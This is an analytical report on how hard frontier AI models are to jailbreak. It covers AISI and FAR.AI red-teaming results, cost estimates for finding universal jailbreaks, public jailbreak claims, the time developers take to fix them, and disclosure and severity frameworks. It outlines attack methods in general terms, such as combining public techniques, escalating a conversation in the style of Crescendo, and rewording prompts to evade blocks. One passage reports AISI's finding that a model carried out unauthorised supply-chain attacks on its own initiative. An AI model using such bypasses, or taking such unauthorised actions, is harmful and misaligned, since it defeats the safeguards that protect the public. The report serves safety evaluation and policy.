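AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for the model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem, so there is no independent confirmation that the changes worked.

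OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that outside red-teamers had found and OpenAI had verified. Those jailbreaks came from separate testing campaigns, and OpenAI does not make the same claim about AISI's jailbreak.

Six hours is nearly as long as AISI needed to break the best biology safeguards in its December report. AISI wrote then that jailbreaks outside biology were often much easier to find, so the GPT-5.5 result is some evidence that OpenAI's cyber defences had improved. But it is only one test, and the subject and possibly the access were different.

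AISI also found GPT-5.5 to be one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. A jailbreak that took the same effort a year earlier would have given an attacker much less capability.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in July, describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by launch, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

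The reported times, "six hours" for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6, are too vague to show that the newer model was no harder to break. OpenAI doesn't give a time for each round, and AISI's testers had inside information and had already spent time on the previous model. But the times don't show the kind of jump that AISI saw between its two unnamed systems.

AISI's jailbreaks don't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find one in GPT-5.6 Sol that same month, because FAR.AI's toolkit only recombined known techniques from the outside, while AISI's specialists could invent new attacks and watch the classifiers react.

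The published evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from testers outside government. The jailbreak red-teaming section of the September card covers OpenAI's own searches and work by four private red-teaming organisations and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, but no government test. The private testers had grey-box access and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI meant to block, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability the attack preserved.

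The result is better than GPT-5.6's. That model was tested for more than a month, and private testers' findings led to changes during that time. The two results are only loosely comparable because OpenAI described the threshold differently in each card. For GPT-5.6, an attack passed the first screen if it produced forbidden output on several examples. OpenAI's own red-teamers, who could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

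In SecureBio's tests, Astra refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. These rates come from a fixed set of requests and can't be converted into hours of expert work.

AISI did test Astra's behaviour in simulations, and reported in September 2026 that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That test concerns what the model does on its own initiative, and even a model that is hard to jailbreak can misbehave this way.

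Expert hours may soon be a less useful measure of a system's strength, because an automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk and said his team was working on better ones. He also expected attacks to become more complex as defences improve, at least in subjects with determined attackers.

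### Independence and secrecy

Unlike Cisco or SPLX, AISI has no defensive product to sell, so it has less reason to exaggerate how weak models are. But it relies on developers for much of its access, and they can decline to provide it. A fault in the version of GPT-5.5 supplied to AISI left the most important question unanswered. OpenAI also wrote the accounts of AISI's work in its own system cards and chose what to include.

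The December report names no models or companies. AISI says it wants to illustrate broad trends, not rank developers, and it withholds the methods behind its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. Keeping jailbreaks secret is sensible, but without the names, outsiders cannot check whether a particular company's next release got weaker. Other teams also cannot repeat the two tests, even if both systems are still on sale.

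AISI adds that for some models released before 2025, it tested a later version than the original. If the 10-minute system was one of these, its developer may have improved it before the test, in which case the original would have been even weaker.

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The GPT-5.5 card lists CAISI among the outside testers of the model's biological and cyber abilities, and AISI as a tester of its cyber abilities and safeguards.

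In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment that found Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The assessment tested capability, not jailbreak resistance, but anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so what it can do is roughly what an attacker can get from it.

### What the extra hours buy

A safeguard that a specialist can break in a day may still be worth having. AISI argues that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually be available in models without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay that point. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same abilities to fix vulnerabilities and governments can prepare.

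AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Even perfect safeguards on a closed model would therefore keep its cyber abilities from attackers for only about half a year before an open-weight model offered something similar. If a developer takes six months to make its safeguards much harder to break, they will by then be protecting a newer, more capable model, and the old model's abilities will already be available elsewhere.

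## What a jailbreak costs to find on different models

In July 2026, FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 attacking xAI's Grok 4.5 with randomly assembled jailbreaks and found 63 universal ones, at about $58 each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded 18, at about $278 each. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's newer models are more resistant. Grok 4.5 was harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.3 on biology, and about the same or easier in the other four domains.

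### How FAR.AI built and judged its attacks

The *AI Security Leaderboard* report starts from 67 jailbreak techniques. Most come from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. FAR.AI rewrote the public ones because developers block the exact wording of popular prompts. Of these techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a document. Another 21 strengthen an attack, 17 disguise the text, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

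These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI tried 1,500 of them. It assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 based on what usually works.

The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the rest give no purpose but ask for technical details that have little legitimate use.

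Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million queries for four models, so FAR.AI filtered the attacks in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tested these on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75%. The first stage should lose few good attacks, because an attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass it 97% of the time.

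Three automated judges checked whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to test the judges. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

Those misses make the 75% threshold stricter in practice. If the judges missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only about 76%. In biology, where the judges missed a third of the harmful answers, it would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten attacks passed the biology threshold on Grok 4.3. Still, the misses may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

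### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | Not given |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The $58 average is therefore what an attacker who guesses blindly would pay, and someone who knows which public techniques work well together would pay much less. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the random and expert success rates ranked almost identically (correlation of 0.93).

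Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that many of the most effective techniques resemble "social engineering a rather credulous individual", and almost none of them works alone.

FAR.AI sent each of the 180 technical requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none.

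### From a search to a price

The $58 figure is the money FAR.AI spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. This may not match an attacker's costs, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and the 63 may include many small variations on the same idea.

FAR.AI therefore also modelled a thrifty attacker who tries candidates in random order, tests each on eight requests, drops those that work on fewer than four, and confirms the rest on 103. The expected cost of the first confirmed jailbreak is

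$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \big[8 + \bar{s}\,(103 - 8)\big] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of one request, and *s̄* is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-request screen, so the bracket is the average number of requests per candidate. *|V|* is the number of candidates, and *w_v* is the chance that candidate *v* passes both the screen and the confirmation, after a discount for less reliable candidates. The fraction is the average number of candidates the attacker tries for each success. *R* is 1 if the successful candidates are all different, and it is higher the more alike they are.

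The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With that many requests, an attacker has about a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works only 75% of the time and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time.

In an invented example, each request costs 5 cents, 100 of 1,000 candidates survive the screen, and the weights *w_v* add up to 20. The attacker uses 8 requests to screen each candidate and 95 more on each survivor, an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate. Finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 / 20 = 50 candidates, which costs about $44. If the successful candidates are near-duplicates and *R* is 3, the cost rises to about $131.

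The next table gives FAR.AI's actual estimates, with and without the eight-request screen.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screen | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screen | $719 | Over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
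| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen | $3,300 | Over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about two to four times as much as jailbreaking Grok 4.5 under every setting FAR.AI tried. The ranking of Grok's domains depends more on how the cost is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, based on a simple average of $24 per jailbreak. In the model of a thrifty attacker, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded. One possible reason is that Grok's cyber jailbreaks were mostly variations on a few ideas, which the simple average doesn't account for.

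### What zero finds in 1,000 tries can show

When a search finds no working candidate, the formula divides by zero, so FAR.AI uses the "rule of three". If a fraction *p* of all candidates work, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three candidates in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average. At 103 requests per candidate and about 41 cents per request, that would cost at least $14,200.

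The bound depends on how many random attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tried 10,000 without success, the bound would have risen to about $142,000 for the same models. The bound also covers only attacks built from FAR.AI's techniques. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations worked, there would still be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The bound also seems too high for an attacker who screens candidates. FAR.AI gives $14,200 both with and without the screen, but its formula implies that screening should make failures much cheaper. An attacker who drops a candidate after eight requests instead of 103 would pay about a thirteenth as much, or roughly $1,100, if nothing survived the screen. The fairest comparison is with an attacker who skips the screen. Grok 4.5's four weak domains cost that attacker $719 to $954, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at least 15 times as expensive to jailbreak, a much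 smaller gap than FAR.AI's "over a hundredfold".

The same $14,200 figure appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on biology, and for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain. The formula uses each model's own price per request, but the figures are identical, so FAR.AI apparently used a common price for the bound. The dollar figures therefore don't show whether Fable 5's biology safeguards are stronger than Grok 4.5's.

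### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, both at high reasoning effort. The comparison is better controlled than most outside tests. The only known difference in settings is that Grok 4.5 had a higher limit on answer length, and FAR.AI found that Grok 4.3's lower limit might have cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers.

The expert-guided attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many or more, and random search found more on it overall. The drop from ten to zero may overstate the improvement in biology, because an attack that worked on 76% of requests on Grok 4.3 and 70% on Grok 4.5 would no longer count as universal, though it would be only slightly less effective.

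FAR.AI's tests of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak suggest how xAI and Google guard against biological misuse. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each service blocked before the model answered, averaged across technical requests and requests with an openly harmful purpose.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
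| Grok 4.5 | 39 | 82 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 90 | 11 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Biology is the only domain where Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked most plain requests this way, and the only one where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either. This suggests that screening outside the model is the main difference. Gleave says developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to prepare for public use. He adds that the line between safe and dangerous requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge concerns ordinary manufacturing.

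GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the chemical and explosives attacks even though it blocked few plain requests in those domains before the model answered. Other layers, such as safety training or checks on the answer, must have stopped the rest. Fable 5 blocked every plain request at that stage, so its zero result is little evidence about the underlying model.

The leaderboard doesn't test harmless requests, so a developer could reach zero by blocking far too much. Gleave says Fable 5 treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology request and passed it to an Opus model.

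### Why zero hides later improvements

Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both scored zero, as did GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Either developer's newer model could still be much more resistant than its older one, because FAR.AI's search can miss rare jailbreaks. If one random attack in 1,000 worked on a model, the search would find none 37% of the time. If one in 10,000 worked, it would find none 90% of the time.

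The leaderboard would also not show the large gain that OpenAI reported from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra with production safeguards off, because GPT-5.6 Sol already had a perfect score on FAR.AI's test with its safeguards on.

A zero doesn't mean skilled attackers will fail either. AISI had broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and Transformer complained in April, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), that the public had only OpenAI's word that its fixes worked. FAR.AI's test two months later is some independent evidence that GPT-5.5's safeguards stopped common public attacks, but it doesn't show whether an expert could have broken them again.

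FAR.AI reports that recent testing by its own team and others found the current safeguards on Claude and GPT much more robust than those of earlier models. It credits more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. The leaderboard began too late to measure this improvement.

### What the test leaves out

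The largest omission is adaptive attacks. FAR.AI excluded them because each needs its own search against the live model, which would cost too much across 1,500 attacks and hundreds of requests. It expects these attacks to be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore probably makes Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look better relative to the weaker models than a stronger test would. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

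The leaderboard covers only five domains, chosen because they include the most dangerous misuse. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that a simple prompt got both ChatGPT and Grok to create graphic sexual and violent images. OpenAI's strong result on weapons and cyberattacks evidently didn't extend to images.

FAR.AI checked whether the answers were detailed and on topic, but not whether they were accurate. Its tests used direct API calls, with no tools or long projects. The first version leaves out open-weight models while FAR.AI works out a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

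A more persistent questioner can get some help from models that pass. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported in November that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to supply information for hypothetical attacks after they first refused. This is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, because it takes only one conversation that yields something useful.

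### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It asks developers to use reasonable, current defences so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably gets detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use, so that no company can claim meeting it requires a research breakthrough. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

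The accompanying recommendations include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, screening inputs and outputs separately, and testing combinations of attacks. Gleave's first choice is to make the model reason before it answers and to monitor that reasoning, because a jailbroken model still tends to describe the harmful action it is about to take.

FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences change, so results under different versions of the standard won't be comparable unless FAR.AI retests the older models.

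### Replies and later models

FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses, but the public version includes no replies from them. Gleave says developers respond very differently to similar findings. One may treat a severe universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another tells FAR.AI, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap."

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but it appears not to have published results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7. OpenAI says it has itself retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and run new automated attacks.

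The best outside hint about newer Grok models comes from F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 on its security index, the lowest among the latest flagship models. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later listed Grok 4.7 at 93.31, slightly above Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 moved from 93.08 to 98.00 between the same two lists, so changes of about five points may mean little, but Grok rose 77 points. Part of that rise could come from the settings, since F5 tested Grok 4.7 at high reasoning effort and reasoning made an earlier Grok much harder to jailbreak. The two scores don't show whether xAI fixed the chemical, nuclear, explosives and cyber weaknesses that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5.

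Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers several of the newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but its published scores can't fill the gap because they mostly concern other risks, such as prompt injection and cheating on tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks were not designed to apply.

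## From launch to first public jailbreak, and from report to fix

People claimed to have jailbroken GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 within a week of each model's launch. Across these releases, the time experts needed to break the best biology safeguards rose from minutes to hours. Claims still come quickly because a single success on a lightly guarded subject is enough to claim a jailbreak. Fixes are slower and harder to date. In the few documented cases, a developer took from under three weeks to several months to block a known jailbreak.

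### Launches and early claims

The table lists early public claims to have jailbroken some of the main releases. Other users may have posted jailbreaks sooner. The entries for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from AIM Intelligence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), a press release from a Seoul company that sells automated red-teaming and filters.

| Model and launch | Public claim | Claimant | Kind of request | Confirmation |
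|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Same day | Users | Various refused topics | Prompts were public and easy to repeat |
| GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | Broken in a couple of hours | Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI | Hate speech, phishing, support for violence | His own account, given to Wired |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX | Mainly improvised weapons | OpenAI's reply did not address the claims directly |
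| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | By 11 Feb 2026 | AIM Intelligence | Not specified | Company's own claim |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 6 Feb 2026 | 11 Feb 2026 | AIM Intelligence | Chemical and biological weapons | Company's own claim |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | By 12 Jun 2026 | Amazon researchers | Finding software flaws | Anthropic confirmed the behaviour but disputed its severity |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Jul 2026 | By 3 Aug 2026 | Not named | Cyberattacks | Reported by AI Frontiers |
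| Grok 4.5, by Jul 2026 | Jul 2026 | FAR.AI | Chemical, nuclear, explosives, cyber | Automated judges, checked against human labels |

The jailbreak claims against GPT-5 came after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, a figure an OpenAI spokesperson gave SC Media. The security company Tenable jailbroke GPT-5 in four messages. Its researchers posed as a student asking about the history of an improvised weapon and kept asking for more detail, much as in Crescendo. The result shows that GPT-5's refusals failed, but an attacker would have gained little from it because instructions for simple incendiary weapons are easy to find elsewhere.

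AIM Intelligence's claim about Opus 4.6 would be more serious because Anthropic defends biology and chemistry more heavily than most other subjects. AIM Intelligence blames a deliberate change by Anthropic that lowered refusals of requests about AI safety research to about 14%, from about 60% for the previous model. It says its testers used this change to reach several forbidden subjects. If so, Anthropic exposed a weakness elsewhere by removing some unnecessary refusals. But the press release doesn't give the number of questions or explain how the answers were checked. In Cisco's tests, Opus 4.6 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.5, although those tests covered a broader mix of subjects.

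The company's headline times are also easy to misread. The "under five minutes" reported for Gemini 3 Pro is how long the attack took, and the model had already been available since November. For Opus 4.6, the wording doesn't make clear whether the 30 minutes began at launch or when the testers started work. The company announced the result five days later.

### Why the interval has hardly grown

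A launch-day claim comes from whoever succeeds first on whichever subject gives way first. Under the waiting-time model applied earlier to AISI's two systems, if *n_d* people attack subject *d* and each would need an average time *T_d* to break it, the average wait for the first success on any subject is

$$\bar{T}_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{\sum_d n_d / T_d}$$

If one attacker works on biology and another on hate speech, and each needs ten minutes on average, the first success comes after five minutes on average. If the developer strengthens the biology safeguards until they take seven hours to break, that average rises to just under ten minutes. Further work on biology could not raise it above ten, because the hate-speech attacker would still need only ten minutes. This would explain why the first jailbreak claims have still come quickly, even though the time experts needed to break the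 biology safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two of the systems AISI tested.

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 gave attackers no easier subject than chemical weapons, and the safeguards held for five days.

Public jailbreak claims are also a biased sample. A security company that jailbreaks a new model on launch day gets press coverage, and SPLX and AIM Intelligence both sell protection against the weaknesses they announce. Researchers who fail to jailbreak a model seldom publish the result. The interval from launch to first public jailbreak therefore partly reflects how quickly companies announce their findings.

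Testing on a fixed schedule avoids some of this bias. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 reports, it was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average against Neon and 71 against Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and Gray Swan takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so an ordinary user would probably need more. But a few dozen skilled people could make 71 attempts in minutes on launch day.

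### Why the government suspended access to Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch. The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic said that day that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learnt of a way to bypass the safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. On 30 June, Anthropic said more firmly that the government had issued the order after discovering the Amazon report.

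Other accounts agree on the cause. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's role. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration described a jailbreak reported by a highly credible partner, and the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable the model. CNAS adds that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5.

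Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said it essentially amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI built a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to long tasks with tools within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal.

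The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. According to Paubox, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

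### How developers fix a jailbreak

Developers can block the wording of a known jailbreak, update a classifier or retrain the model. In an emergency, they can also withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version. They rarely publish how long any of this takes, but dates are available for a few cases.

| Remedy | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under five hours after the order |
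| Return to an earlier version | OpenAI's o4-mini, June 2025 | Less than a week after deployment |
| Update a classifier | Claude Fable 5, Amazon's technique | At most 18 days after the order |
| Block known prompts | GPT-3.5, 2023 | Within the five months between two snapshots |
| Retrain the model | Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | 12 weeks between releases |

The first figure comes from Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute on the evening of the order. The API stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

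Blocking a pattern means detecting text that matches or resembles a known jailbreak and refusing any prompt that contains it. This needs no change to the model, but attackers can reword the jailbreak, as Shen and colleagues did to get around OpenAI's apparent patch to GPT-3.5.

A developer updates a classifier by adding examples of the new jailbreak to its training data and checking how many harmless requests the new version blocks. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 18 days include the government's review, so the training probably took less time.

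Retraining changes the model's own behaviour, so it can help where no classifier is running. But it is the slowest fix for Claude users, who must switch to a newly named version to benefit. The 12 weeks in the table is the gap between two releases, not the time Anthropic spent on any one jailbreak. Retraining can also create other weaknesses, as the persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 suggest.

Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI reply in AI Frontiers that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Amazon's technique supports their view in one case, but it was narrow. Anthropic concedes in its draft severity scale that some jailbreaks may exploit a basic ability of the model and take a long time to patch.

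### How long prompts last

In their 2023 collection, Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days. A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, but the team's tests on model snapshots suggest that many of the collected jailbreaks kept working on GPT-3.5 until sometime between June and November 2023. GPT-4 was already much more resistant to the popular AIM prompt by June, so OpenAI apparently patched the two models at different speeds.

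Shen's team identified 28 accounts that had kept improving jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. Attackers like these are ready to revise a prompt as soon as a fix blocks it.

Nobody has published comparable jailbreak lifetimes for the systems of 2026. Developers now monitor their traffic more closely, and Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It has also promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Neither commitment specifies how long it will take for a jailbreak to stop working.

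Some reports may not lead to a fix. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had elicited step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Nine months later, FAR.AI found that universal jailbreaks still worked on Grok 4.5 for chemistry, though nobody has said whether Barton-Cooper's was among them.

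### Bounty programmes and secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings that the developer grades against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement also requires participants to get its consent before disclosing jailbreaks it has already fixed.

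Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google instead directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement of their report.

Secrecy is useful because criminals could use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. But a permanent ban on disclosure hides how often safeguards fail and how quickly developers fix them. Researchers with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not know whether they are allowed to warn the other companies. Some prefer to post their findings on X, which gives attackers the method immediately.

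Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding through HackerOne without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The programme pays nothing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure that followed the government's order. Both have a stake in the question, because Barton-Cooper's report to xAI went unanswered and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers.

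The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes an arrangement through which members can privately exchange jailbreaks, hostile inputs and other ways of defeating safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the arrangement.

They also propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the one that has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, give developers a limited period to fix the problem, and then let the researcher publish. It would also report how long each model's developer took to fix a jailbreak, which would fill much of the gap in the record of patch times.

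### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework is meant to help developers decide which reported cyber jailbreaks to fix first. It scores each jailbreak on four factors, and Tom's Hardware describes what the lowest and highest scores on each factor mean.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Close to a model without safeguards |
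| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope determine the severity score, and the other two factors determine the likelihood score. Raters combine the two scores into a final rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the other factors can change that rating. A score of zero still requires ordinary repairs.

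The framework closely resembles Anthropic's July draft, which used the same four ideas. In that draft, if a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, raters label it informational and stop there. They can raise the calculated rating if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Either version of the scale would have focused the argument over the Amazon report on capability gain. Anthropic would presumably have scored the gain at zero, since other public models could find the same flaws. An official who believed that Fable 5 gave attackers more than those models did would have scored it higher. The scale helps locate the disagreement, but somebody still has to test the jailbreak against other models and decide who is right. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this for the US government.

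CNAS also proposes a factor called depth, which the Forum's scale doesn't score separately. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation or a long task with tools. Scoring it would have lowered the rating of the GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak that OpenAI's blocking usually stopped partway through a task.

Most of the launch-day claims in the first table fall outside the Forum's scale because they concern weapons, hate speech or violence. The reporting platform 0DIN already covers some of these subjects. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how much prohibited content a model produces on subjects such as illegal drugs and chemical or biological threats (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). A detailed recipe that anyone can find in a library could therefore score highly with 0DIN but would count as adding nothing under the Forum's approach.

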